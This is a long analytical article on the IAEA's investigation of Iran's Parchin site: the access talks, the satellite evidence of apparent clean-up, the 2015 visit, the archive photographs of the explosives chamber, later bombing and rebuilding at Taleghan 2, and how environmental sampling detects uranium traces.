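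### Two visits to the wrong buildings

The IAEA had already visited Parchin twice in 2005. In January, Iran voluntarily let inspectors into one of four areas that interested the agency. Iran allowed the agency to choose the area but asked it to keep the number of buildings low. The inspectors chose five buildings, walked around them freely and took samples. Laboratories found no sign of nuclear material in the samples. The second visit, on 1 November, had the same result.

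The inspectors had chosen the areas from the satellite imagery available at the time, and none contained the building with the cylinder. The agency located that building only in March 2011. By then it knew of the berm, and a second critique, SIPRI (2016), argued that this was its main clue. Kelley thought the berm was a weak basis for the identification, because Parchin is an explosives factory with many berms and this one was among the smallest. He considered it just as likely to be a shield against the beam of an industrial X-ray machine. An X-ray shield would not clear the building of suspicion, though, because the IAEA's information about the suspected experiments also included flash X-rays.

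Iran, by contrast, argued that the 2005 visits had settled the matter. In a reply that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 14 December 2012* (2012), it recalled that a senior agency official had declared the matter concluded after the visits and said that it would be "part of history". Iran objected that the agency had now reopened it on the word of hostile intelligence services. Iran had reason to expect a closed matter to stay closed, but visits to five buildings out of hundreds could not settle much.

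### The talks over access

The IAEA identified the building to Iran in January 2012, ten months after finding it. Its published report of November 2011 had already described a building at Parchin with a large cylinder inside and a berm next to it, so anyone at the site who knew of such a place had about two months' warning. Satellite images show almost no activity there until February, so if Iran used that time, it did so out of sight.

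The IAEA (2012) stated that its team asked to visit Parchin in both of the first two rounds of talks, on 29–31 January and 20–21 February 2012, but its final assessment, three years later, dated the first request for the particular location there to February. The visible work at the site began at about the time of the request, whichever date is used.

Iran could refuse because its standing agreement with the IAEA gave the agency regular access only to declared nuclear facilities, and Parchin was not one of them. In February 2006 Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In 2010 Security Council resolution 1929 had called on Iran to give the agency immediate access to every site it requested, but Iran considered the resolution illegal.

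Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency negotiated a "structured approach", a written plan for working through all the agency's questions about possible weapons research. Iran wanted to take the questions topic by topic in a fixed order. For each topic, the agency would hand over the documents behind its suspicions, Iran would answer, the two sides would agree on any visit, and the agency would then close the topic for good. Iran said nobody could visit Parchin until both sides had signed the plan.

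The agency wanted to pursue several topics at once because it thought they were connected. It insisted on being able to ask follow-up questions, return to old topics if new evidence turned up, and share documents only when it judged this would help. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2013), it added that it could not be expected to tell Iran at the outset how, when and where it would carry out its checks. It cited Parchin as the reason, because Iran had begun extensive work there after the agency named the location.

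Iran's demands had some justification. It had agreed to an earlier work plan in 2007 and believed it had settled all six issues on the list by 2008, but the agency then raised more. It also objected to answering accusations based on documents it could not examine. The IAEA's previous Director General had made much the same complaint in 2009, when he urged the states that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them. These states were often protecting their sources, which is understandable, but it meant Iran had to respond to a slide presentation instead of the documents themselves.

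The main difficulty was the closing of topics. If Iran had signed the plan it wanted, finished cleaning the building and then let inspectors in once, they would have found little, and the agency would have had to close the topic based on a visit that Iran had had months to prepare for. Cleaning the building would have helped Iran less if the agency had kept the right to return and ask more questions. Iran also made clear that it did not intend to repeat the visit. On 6 March 2012, Reuters' *Iran to allow IAEA visit Parchin military site* (2012) quoted Iran's mission in Vienna as promising access "one more time", on the grounds that entry to a military site was time-consuming.

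Iran and the IAEA also disagreed about what they had settled in earlier talks. According to Iran, negotiators meeting in Vienna in mid-February 2012 had decided to put off Parchin until after the March meeting of the agency's board, and the IAEA team broke this understanding within days on instructions from the Director General, Yukiya Amano. The agency's reports that August and November do not mention any such understanding. Iran also said that the agency had declined its offers of access on two other topics, detonators and the triggering of high explosives, and of a visit to Marivan, where the agency suspected a large explosives experiment. If so, the agency gave up useful access in order to press for the building that Iran least wanted to show it.

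On 14 and 15 May 2012, Iran repeated that access to Parchin would have to wait for the plan. Amano flew to Tehran a week later, where Saeed Jalili, Iran's chief negotiator, told him that the remaining differences were no obstacle to an agreement. The two sides reached no agreement in June or August. In September the agency's board called for access as a first step, and early in 2013, according to Naharnet, a Lebanese news site, Amano asked for access "whether or not agreement has been reached on the structured approach". By May 2013 the two sides had held ten rounds of talks without result.

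### What the satellites photographed

The agency's pictures from February 2005 to January 2012 show virtually no activity at or near the building, so the change in February 2012 stands out.

The IAEA described the first new satellite pictures that August in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012). They showed large amounts of liquid running out of the building, equipment standing outside, and cars and trucks coming and going. Workers also removed pipework and other fixtures from the outside of the building. If they were hosing down the interior, the water could have carried away particles of metal and explosive from the floor and walls. If the pipes had ventilated a firing chamber, dust from the tests would have settled inside them, and inspectors would have wanted to wipe them for samples. However, satellite pictures cannot show whether water is dirty or clean, and builders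 also use a lot of water when they cut concrete.

By March, diplomats were telling reporters that crews might be erasing traces of a neutron initiator. According to BICOM, a British organisation that follows Israeli affairs, the diplomats could not confirm this.

In late May the agency showed diplomats a picture dated 25 May, ten days after the talks in Vienna had ended. Arms Control Wonk's *Say "Landscape Architect" in Farsi* (2012), a blog post by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, relays what they told Reuters, which was that workers had dismantled two side buildings and scraped the ground. The IAEA later reported that five buildings or structures had been removed by May, along with power lines, fences and all the paved roads. Outbuildings can hold important evidence. When the agency investigated a bombed and bulldozed site in Syria in 2008, Kelley noted, most of the man-made uranium particles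 it found were in an adjacent building. Side buildings may also hold cables, instrument mounts or a control room, which would help to show what the main building was for. The fences and roads were less valuable, but they showed where guards had drawn the boundary and where heavy loads had travelled.

In August a cover hid the main building, and by November another building was covered too. The covers stopped satellites from photographing what people took out or put in. Behind the cover, or after it came off, workers removed, replaced or refurbished the outer walls and replaced part of the roof, and any new surfaces would carry no old particles. An opening in the roof or wall would also have been the obvious way to remove a steel cylinder nearly 19 metres long, although no published picture shows one leaving.

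The agency's report of 16 November 2012, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2012), has the fullest list of changes. Workers had scraped more than 25 hectares, about 35 football pitches. They then dug deeper at the location itself and laid new earth there. This would remove uranium, tungsten or explosive residue that had fallen on the ground outside. Contractors also prepare building sites in much the same way, by stripping the topsoil, digging out soft ground, bringing in fill and packing it down.

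Iran next asphalted part of the site, in the spring of 2013. On 22 May the IAEA (2013) reported that, since its previous report in February, Iran had spread, levelled and compacted material over most of the site and asphalted a significant part of it. In August it reported no further significant changes. In 2012 Iran had been tearing up paved roads at the site. The paving is often misdated to that year because most of the work took place then and people usually describe the whole operation as one event.

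Inspectors could in principle drill through the asphalt and sample the soil underneath, but by then the earth directly below it was new. In August 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank that published many of the commercial pictures, argued that the paving would make soil sampling very hard and would probably cover up evidence effectively (quoted by the blog emptywheel, 2013).

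Work then slowed. In *No Significant Changes Visible at Parchin Nuclear Site*, David Albright and Serena Kelleher-Vergantini of the same institute compared pictures from 13 August and 27 November 2013 and found the asphalt unchanged and a central area still unpaved. Work picked up again in 2014. That May, Reuters' *Satellite images show Iran continues construction at N-site* (2014) described a confidential IAEA report of further building activity, while Iran still refused inspectors access.

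Most of the visible work therefore took about 15 months, from February 2012 to May 2013. Inspectors waited nearly three times as long for access, so Iran did not have to rush whatever it wanted to do at the site.

### Construction or clean-up?

Iran gave more than one explanation for the activity at Parchin. On 29 August 2012 it wrote to the IAEA that the allegation of nuclear work there was "baseless" and that the recent activities had nothing to do with the location the agency had specified. It attributed the trucks and moved soil to a new road, needed because a dam had flooded the old one. It gave this account in a note dated June 2012 and again in another that September, which the IAEA circulated as *Communications dated 18 March 2013* (2013). By July 2013 Iran was using the same explanation for the asphalt. Two years later, when the accusation came up again, *Iran's Response to Allegations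 of Sanitization Activity at Parchin Military Complex* (2015), from Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN, added that a complex of that size always has construction going on somewhere.

There probably was a road. Kelley, who had no reason to favour Iran, also thought workers had knocked down an outbuilding to make way for one. But a road does not explain the new walls, new roof, missing pipework or prolonged flow of water from the building. Those changes were at the specified location, so the letter of 29 August was wrong even if everything Iran did there was innocent.

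Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed Iran's atomic energy organisation, argued that a clean-up would have been pointless because nobody can clean away nuclear traces. He was partly right, since uranium particles are very hard to remove completely. But a test that uses tungsten in place of uranium leaves no nuclear traces, and workers can remove a steel chamber, its cables and its pipes. People also attempt clean-ups that are bound to fail, especially when they don't know how well laboratories can detect what remains.

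Kelley based his case on where the digging was. In June 2012 he examined a picture on which the Institute for Science and International Security had marked three patches of disturbed earth. He argued in *Kelley on Parchin* (Kelley, 2012) that almost all of this earth lay outside the fence. One patch looked like the foundation for a new structure, another still had its old trees and bushes, and the third had been used for dumping soil since at least 2000. The ground beside the building, where contamination would have been worst, was untouched. "Time will tell," he wrote. Lewis, who published the piece on his blog, was more jaded about what he called the landscaping.

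Later evidence partly contradicted Kelley. By November the IAEA was reporting deep excavation at the location itself. In January 2013 Kelley accepted that bulldozers had worked over about 25 hectares and that earth-moving had reached the ground east of the building. His argument now relied on the west side, which was undisturbed apart from some parking pads close to the wall. He also disputed the IAEA's list. He could find only one demolished outbuilding, probably a garage, instead of five, and he identified the bright pink covering as foam insulation for a new roof.

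Some of this disagreement may be over what counts as a building. Kelley counted four significant buildings in the compound, and at least two were still standing, so the agency's five "buildings or structures" must have included some small ones. He was probably also right about the insulation, since workers had stacked more of it beside the buildings and then reroofed them. The IAEA still kept the five demolitions and the shrouding in its final assessment. It did not publish the pictures behind its count in these reports, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

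A larger problem with Kelley's argument from the untouched ground is his own account of how the agency takes samples. He explained that all soil contains natural uranium, so competent inspectors looking for a few man-made particles would wipe surfaces inside the building rather than sample the soil. If so, someone removing evidence who knew this would have concentrated on the interior and had no reason to dig up the ground to the west. The untouched ground is therefore what one would expect from either ordinary building work or a well-informed cleanup. Kelley allowed that the refurbishment "might include attempts to clean it inside".

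The IAEA did not answer him point by point, but its assessment grew more severe as the work went on. In August 2012 it expected the changes to have "significantly hampered" its checks by the time it gained access. By November it expected them to have "seriously undermined" those checks, a phrase it was still using in 2015. The IAEA was judging what inspectors would be able to find, whatever Iran's reason for the work. Genuine road-building could have caused the same damage.

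The timing is the best evidence of Iran's motive. The site had been quiet for almost seven years, and heavy work began at about the time the agency asked to see it. A clean-up is the more likely explanation, though the timing doesn't show what Iran was cleaning up. An innocent government might have tidied up before visitors came, as Iraqi officers did in 2002, or wanted to hide some conventional weapons work. But a government with nothing to hide at that building could also have let inspectors in first and repaired the roof afterwards.

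The pictures show only the outside of the buildings, so they could not settle the question. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini, who suspected Iran of a clean-up, wrote that "we cannot see what is happening inside the buildings". The IAEA also could not tell when any equipment had left. Member states had told it that officials halted the suspected weapons programme in late 2003, and that staff then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces so that little would identify the work. At about that time, Iran completely cleared another suspected site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, and said that it was returning the land to the city. The agency's series of pictures showing little activity at Parchin begins in February 2005, when the chamber could already have been gone for a year.

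## Parchin since 2015: what inspection and a stolen archive showed

On 20 September 2015 Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, and Tero Varjoranta, his head of safeguards, entered the building at Parchin that the agency had asked to see 43 months earlier and found it empty. In 2018 Israel published photographs from a captured Iranian archive that show a large steel chamber in what appears to be the same building. The photographs make it very likely that the chamber existed, but they do not show when Iran removed it.

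### The terms of the visit

Iran agreed to the visit as part of a wider settlement. In July 2015 it concluded a nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers. On 14 July Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi also signed a "road-map" for resolving the agency's questions about past weapons work by the end of the year. According to SIPRI's *Environmental sampling in Iran* (2016), the road-map came with two separate arrangements, one on the weapons allegations in general and one on Parchin.

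The Parchin arrangement was confidential, but a draft leaked. Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* transcribes it in full, and two officials told the reporters that the final version was no different. Under the draft, as quoted in Fox News' *Copy of Iran side deal backs reports Tehran would have major role* (2016), Iran would give the IAEA photographs and videos of the location, and environmental samples, "taking into account military concerns". The draft allowed seven samples at the suspect site and an unspecified number outside the complex, according to Al Arabiya's *What the secret agreement between Iran and the U.N. says* (2015).

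IAEA inspectors normally wipe surfaces themselves to collect samples. At Parchin, Iranian technicians did it in the days before Amano arrived. A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation said they had worked "in the absence of IAEA inspectors", The Jordan Times reported. Murphy and Nasralla's *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* had cited Western diplomats as saying that IAEA experts at Parchin would observe and oversee the technicians. Both accounts could be true if the experts were elsewhere in the complex, watching on a screen.

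Varjoranta listed the precautions, according to the blog Uskowi on Iran (2015), which cited an Associated Press report. Video and still cameras recorded the sampling, and satellite positioning tracked where it took place. The agency had agreed to the sampling points and made sure the technicians followed the procedure step by step. It then took the samples to Vienna under its usual chain of custody, and Amano vouched for their authenticity.

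A dishonest technician could have wiped the wrong building, swapped the samples afterwards, or wiped the right surface badly. The cameras and position tracking protected well against the first, and the chain of custody against the second. These measures did much less to prevent the third, because a camera doesn't show how hard a technician presses. An inspector in the room can also change the sampling plan after noticing a crack in the floor or an old drain. Amano and Varjoranta saw the interior only after the technicians had finished, too late for anything they noticed to guide the sampling.

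Olli Heinonen, who had held Varjoranta's job, knew of no other case in which the IAEA had let a country suspected of nuclear weapons work collect the samples itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015). Amano defended the arrangement by saying that the agency had "in certain circumstances" let states help with its work before (Amano, in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*). That does not really answer Heinonen's objection, which was to letting a country under suspicion collect the samples.

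Still, the results make outright cheating less likely, because the samples contained no traces of the chemicals that Iran said it had stored in the building. Anyone rigging the samples would have had good reason to leave such traces.

### What the agency found

Amano told reporters that the building contained no equipment and showed signs of recent renovation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA accesses Iranian site*. In December the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) added that the floor had "an unusual cross-section" and that the ventilation system looked incomplete. The agency did not explain what was unusual about the floor. A filled-in pit or the base of a heavy machine would fit the description, but so might a floor relaid in stages.

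Iran said the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives. The laboratories did not detect explosives or their ingredients that would have pointed to long-term storage.

This counts against Iran's account but doesn't quite refute it. By then workers had renovated the building inside and out, and work on that scale removes residues that would support Iran's account as well as those that would contradict it. If Iran had kept chemicals there, it had probably destroyed its own best evidence, much as Iraq did when it secretly destroyed weapons in 1991.

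The laboratories also found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. Natural uranium has the same mix of isotopes as its ore, so the particles had not come from enriched bomb material, but they could have come from a dummy core or another test component. They could also have been carried in, on a boot for example, from one of the declared sites where Iran processed natural uranium. The agency reported the particles in a footnote and judged, reasonably on the evidence it had in 2015, that so few were "not sufficient to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material".

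The agency concluded that its samples and satellite images did not support what Iran said the building was for, and that Iran's work at the location since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to carry out effective verification. Neither conclusion is a finding that Iran had tested bomb components there. All the agency could establish about the chamber was that it was not in the building on the day of the visit.

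### Kelley's case that the chamber never existed

Ten days after the visit, Robert Kelley offered a simpler explanation for the empty building, which was that it had never held a chamber. In *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, he worked out what Iran would have had to do to get rid of one.

He estimated from similar Soviet designs that the steel vessel weighed about 200 tonnes and had walls 7 to 10 centimetres thick. A block of reinforced concrete around it, some 9 metres long and 7.6 metres wide and high, would have added about 700 tonnes. Workers would have had to break the concrete out of its steel mesh piece by piece, cutting each bar as they exposed it. Then they would have had to cut the vessel into about 200 one-tonne pieces and truck everything away. Explosives would have been the best way to break up the concrete, but nobody had blown up the building.

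Kelley accepted that this was possible but thought someone would very likely have noticed. The United States could photograph the building several times a day, and nobody had reported the crowds of workers and dump trucks that he would have expected. As far as Kelley knew, Amano had seen no trace of a foundation for the block. Kelley also doubted that Azarab, the Iranian factory said to have made the vessel, could make anything so large. He suspected that the whole story came from a book describing a future project in Russia.

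Kelley still had to explain the building work. He argued that Iran had been testing how good the IAEA's intelligence was, by disturbing the site and seeing what evidence the agency produced. This is the weakest part of his case. Iran was under heavy sanctions at the time, partly because of its nuclear programme, and three years of added suspicion would have been a lot to accept just to learn how well the agency read satellite pictures.

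His argument about the missing trucks is better, but the removal would not have needed many trucks. The chamber and its block came to 900 tonnes of steel and concrete, or 45 loads at 20 tonnes a truck. One truck a day could have cleared them in under seven weeks, and the visible work lasted about 15 months. Much of that work was earth-moving. If bulldozers scraped only 10 centimetres of soil from the 25 hectares that the IAEA measured, they disturbed about 40,000 tonnes, more than forty times the weight of the chamber and block. Workers could have broken up the concrete indoors and sent it out with other rubble. A cover also hid the building from above for part of the time.

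Iran might also have removed the chamber before the IAEA's series of pictures begins, in which case there was no removal to photograph in 2012. The final assessment, published two months after Kelley wrote, also mentioned the odd floor. That may have been a trace of the foundation he thought was missing, although the agency did not describe it that way.

In 2015 these replies showed that Iran could have removed a chamber, but not that one had ever existed. Kelley could fairly say that nobody had published a reliable photograph of one.

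### The photographs and the memo

On 30 April 2018 Israel's Prime Minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israel had taken a nuclear archive from Tehran. It contained about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs. *New Information about the Parchin Site* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018), written for the Institute for Science and International Security, is the fullest study of the Parchin material. Heinonen and Frank Pabian, who helped write it, had both been inspectors, and Pabian had served as a chief inspector in Iraq.

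The photographs show a large cylindrical chamber, with a big concrete block around the middle, inside a building that the Iranian documents call Taleghan 1. Albright and colleagues matched these features in the photographs to satellite images of the building that Amano had visited: the concrete-faced earth bank at one end, a grey door, a row of windows, two vent stacks, a covered tank and a manhole. The chamber stood slightly east of the building's centre line, as the cylinder does in a satellite picture from 2000. A fence in one photograph also appears in satellite images from 2004 to 2011 but had gone by May 2012.

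Other photographs show workers making a large chamber in a factory. Albright and colleagues thought this was probably the Azarab works in Arak, whose capacity Kelley had doubted. This identification is less certain than the one at Parchin because it relies on comparing the inside of one factory with the outside of another. But if the pictures are genuine, Iran had a factory that could make such a vessel, even if it wasn't Azarab.

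The most useful document is a report on a test in the chamber on 15 February 2003, written by a health and safety manager who wanted to know whether the chamber leaked. The technicians pumped out the air, detonated a device containing a "raw material", and measured no radiation outside. They washed the inside with the chamber's built-in shower, waited 24 hours for the residue to settle, and opened the door.

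The ventilation was too weak, so toxic gases from the explosive escaped into the room and staff breathed them in. A worker in protective clothing then went in, took samples and cleaned up by hand. The waste contained more uranium than normal background levels, though less than the American safety limits the manager used for comparison. The manager cleared the chamber for regular tests as long as nobody used the shower.

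The report refers to the raw material as "U" at one point and also mentions "neutron source tests". Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had probably tested a neutron initiator made of uranium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Slides dated May 2003 and titled "Results of Taleghan Test" show neutron detectors, which would be of little use in making diamonds, set up against a large chamber.

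The safety report also provides a plausible explanation for the two uranium particles found in 2015. If somebody had opened a chamber containing uranium dust in a badly ventilated room and scrubbed it by hand, a few grains could easily have survived a later renovation. The particles are especially useful as evidence because Iranian technicians, not Israel, collected them, and the IAEA published the result more than two years before Netanyahu's announcement.

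All the documents and photographs, however, came through Israel, which was campaigning against the nuclear deal and chose what to release. It published five slides from a presentation of at least ten. Albright and colleagues, who had suspected a clean-up at Parchin for years, worked from this selection and from interviews with Israeli officials. They wrote that the IAEA still needed to vet the material fully. A forger could have copied the doors and vents from satellite pictures and, in 2018, written a safety report to fit the two particles.

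But a forger would have needed to invent a lot of dull detail, including the faulty ventilation, and make it all agree with the IAEA's older evidence. The photographs are much more likely to be genuine, and Kelley was probably wrong to doubt that the chamber existed. He may still have been right that it was badly suited to its purpose. In 2013 he had called it too large for testing neutron initiators, which is what Iran seems to have used it for.

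The published material does not explain the chamber's removal. The photographs taken inside date from the early 2000s, and nobody has shown where the cut-up steel went. The safety report cleared the chamber for regular tests but cannot show how many followed. Iran may therefore have dismantled the chamber in 2004 and spent 2012 removing only what was left, such as contaminated pipes, wall panels and the foundation.

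### The second chamber

The archive also contained pictures of a second, smaller chamber in another building at the site, Taleghan 2. The building was about 40 metres long and stood at the north end of the compound, set into a hillside that would have stopped flying debris. It also housed a flash X-ray machine. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* (2024), Iran reportedly used the building in 2003 to test a small version of the system for setting off a bomb's main explosive charge evenly from all sides. Photographs show a sphere about eight centimetres across beside the equipment.

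No inspector entered Taleghan 2. The IAEA had asked about the large cylinder, so its request, the talks and the 2015 arrangement all concerned a single location at Parchin, where its officials entered one building. Its public reports did not discuss Taleghan 2 as a test site. Asking for access to more buildings would also have been difficult when Iran was refusing to open even one.

Iran had no such gap in its knowledge. After 2012 its workers also extensively modified Taleghan 2, partly under the pink covering that Kelley took for roof insulation and Albright and colleagues took for a plastic sheet. If they were removing evidence, they could start on a building the agency had not yet thought to ask for. The institute judged that the second chamber and the X-ray machine were probably gone afterwards.

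The agency could have asked again once the archive became public, as Albright and colleagues urged. But by the institute's account, the IAEA's public reports did not discuss even Taleghan 1 between December 2015 and late 2024. Albright and colleagues partly blamed the American government, which had decided not to require a full answer about Parchin as a condition of the nuclear deal. That decision may have helped secure the deal, but it left the agency with little leverage to ask for a second visit.

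### Bombing, rebuilding and concrete

After the clean-up, Taleghan 2 looked abandoned for several years. From 2021, satellite pictures showed an occasional vehicle and new equipment outside. On 25 October 2024, Israel bombed and destroyed the building. The news site Axios reported that the building had recently held equipment for making a plastic explosive used in nuclear weapon designs. The institute said a Western government had confirmed recent weapons-related work there. Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, said the IAEA had no information that nuclear material had ever been present. Such work does not require nuclear material, so the reports and Grossi's statement could both be right.

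Within ten days, Iran had put a makeshift roof over the ruins and screens around them, and workers were sorting the debris. By 24 November the screens were gone. The institute thought Iran was hiding the removal of sensitive equipment. This looks like site sanitization, although any army would probably hide the wreckage of a secret workshop from its enemy.

Iran then began to rebuild. The Institute for Science and International Security first noticed a new support building in May 2025, according to its *New Construction Identified at Taleghan 2*. By November Iran was building a long hall around a metal cylinder, which the institute's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* described as a possible new explosives chamber. In December workers started to pour concrete over it, and by mid-January 2026 they had covered most of the site, according to *Imagery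 Update* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026). A high wall surrounded the site, with a concrete plant inside the wall and new anti-aircraft guns nearby. The satellite pictures did not show what the new building was for. By February soil covered the concrete, according to L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions*.

The concrete did not protect the site from several bunker-busting bombs in March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* attributed the attack to Israel's air force. American forces would not say whether they had dropped their largest bunker-buster there, according to TWZ's *Did B-2s Just Drop GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators*. In June Iran capped the holes with concrete. A satellite picture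 from 13 September shows cranes, bulldozers and concrete mixers at work and a large tarpaulin over the damaged building.

Pouring concrete over a building to protect it from bombs is hardening, which preserves what is inside, whereas sanitization removes or hides it. From above, much of this work resembles that of 2012, with covers, trucks and a lot of moved earth. But the concrete at Taleghan 2 went over a new building, between two air attacks, when no inspection was expected. The designers also left entrances, so inspectors could still have entered if Iran had let them.

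The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Shows Sanitization Effort at the Attacked Mojdeh Site* describes a case closer to the older pattern. In June 2025, Israel bombed Mojdeh, the headquarters of the organisation that took over from Iran's earlier weapons programme. Pictures from July and August show Iran rapidly demolishing the damaged buildings. The institute thought this was probably an attempt to remove evidence, because the IAEA had linked the site to the weapons programme but never visited it. However, cities also demolish damaged buildings simply because they are dangerous.

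A single project can serve both purposes. The tarpaulin at Taleghan 2 makes it harder for Israel to choose its next target and for anyone else to see what workers carry in or out. Satellite pictures alone will rarely be enough to tell the two motives apart. It helps to know whether the work began after a bombing or after an inspection request, and whether the trucks were full when they arrived or when they left.

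### Access to the bombed sites

By November 2026 the IAEA had lost access to far more important places than Parchin. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged ones since. These include declared facilities, which Iran's standing agreement with the agency requires it to open.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran also agreed there to report on the damaged facilities and the nuclear material in them, according to IAEA (2026). Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn, as Grossi told the agency's board in IAEA (2025). But Iran then declared the agreement void, and an agency report in November found that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

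The war of 2026 made matters worse. The board passed a resolution in June demanding access, and three months later the UK government complained in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in Iran* (2026) that Iran had ignored it. Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power station on 12–15 September. Grossi told the board in November that those were the only inspections in Iran that quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

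The main worry is the uranium. At the time of the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for ten bombs. The agency should check such material every month under its own guidelines, but it has not been able to since June 2025. It has therefore lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of how much material there is and where. Inspectors could later count what Iran presented, but they would find it much harder to show that nothing was missing.

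In June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran argues that nobody can expect normal inspections from a country under attack. In September it called them "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. In November it told the agency that talks could not go ahead while the American president was threatening Iranian nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential.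 At the board meeting Iran's ambassador said that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

The fear behind this is reasonable. Inspectors' reports would show which parts of a damaged site had survived, and Iran's enemies have bombed some sites more than once. After the spying inside UNSCOM, no government can assume that inspectors will keep such information to themselves. But Iran could reduce the risk without refusing access altogether, for instance by letting inspectors check the uranium at a place it chooses. The IAEA has suggested similar "technical and gradual measures", though it has not specified that one, and says it could return at short notice. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that Grossi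 saw no technical obstacle to access.

By then the wait had lasted 17 months. A full return to routine inspections would not by itself give inspectors access to Taleghan 2, because it is not a declared facility.

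## What cleaning fails to remove

Inspectors have found uranium dust in a renovated workshop and on ground that bulldozers had scraped. At one Iranian site they found it 16 years after most of the buildings came down. But Iran managed to clean one important site, and at the others inspectors could seldom tell from the dust alone what people had been doing.

### From a cotton cloth to an isotope ratio

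Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces or collecting soil and analysing the particles for traces of nuclear or chemical work. The IAEA says the wiping method began in Iraq in the 1990s, when bombing had prevented inspectors from sampling a nuclear facility in the usual way. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Union's scientific service, the method works because every process leaks a little material, however tightly it is sealed.

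An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth 10 centimetres square and seals the cloth in a bag. The best places to wipe are those that cleaners miss, such as the top of a duct. Laboratory staff first screen the whole cloth to learn roughly what is on it and choose their methods.

Inspectors most want to know the mix of uranium isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 90 per cent for weapons.

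In bulk analysis, the laboratory dissolves everything on the cloth and measures the average mix. The IAEA has used this method for amounts of uranium below a billionth of a gram. But an average can hide the most important particle. If a cloth carries 999 particles of natural uranium and one equally large particle of weapons-grade uranium, the average is about 0.8 per cent uranium-235, which looks almost natural.

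Laboratories therefore also measure particles one at a time. In the older of the two main methods, technicians put the dust in a research reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms. The fragments leave tiny tracks that show where the particles are. Technicians then move each particle to a metal filament and heat it until it gives off charged atoms. A magnet bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, so a detector can count each isotope separately. The process can take weeks or months.

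In the newer method, which the agency adopted in 2011, a beam of charged atoms knocks material off each particle, and a magnet sorts that material by weight. The method works on particles about a micrometre across, roughly a seventieth of the width of a human hair. Neither method is cheap or quick, according to a workshop abstract, *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026).

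The agency's instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium. A uranium oxide particle one micrometre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram and contains about ten billion uranium atoms. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so such a particle loses about 30 atoms in 20 years. Uranium dust that settled in a crack in 2003 will still be there unless somebody has removed it.

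Removing enough of it is hard. A single gram makes about 200 billion particles of this size. Suppose a gram escapes into a building with 1,000 square metres of floors, walls and ceilings, and a crew removes all but one particle in a million. About 200,000 particles remain, or two for every patch the size of an inspector's cloth. If the crew misses only one in a hundred million, inspectors have to wipe about 50 such patches to pick up one particle. Stephan Vogt, who heads the IAEA's environmental sample laboratory, compares the problem to cleaning a kitchen, where a speck of dust always remains. The comparison no longer holds if someone demolishes the building and takes away the rubble.

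The isotopes in a particle show only some of what people did with the uranium. Enrichment changes the mix of isotopes, and so does a reactor, which turns some uranium-235 into uranium-236, an isotope almost absent from nature. Drilling the metal, machining it into a bomb part or crushing it with explosives does not change the mix. A particle's chemistry can also show, for instance, that it came from a plant that converts ore into other compounds. Design work on a computer leaves no particles.

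### Four cleaned places

| Place | Cleaning | From first request to sampling | Uranium in the samples | From sampling to a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Tehran | Renovation, 2003 | About half a year | Low and highly enriched | Two months to Iran's admission of enrichment tests; over four years on the highly enriched particles |
| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | All buildings razed, December 2003 to March 2004 | Weeks | None, by Iran's account | Nearly 18 years |
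| Dair Alzour, Syria | Wreckage cleared and built over after bombing in September 2007 | About two months | Natural, man-made particles | Three years to "very likely" a reactor; 18 to confirmation |
| Turquzabad, Tehran | Containers removed and ground scraped, July 2018 to February 2019 | Weeks | Natural, low enriched and slightly depleted | Six years |

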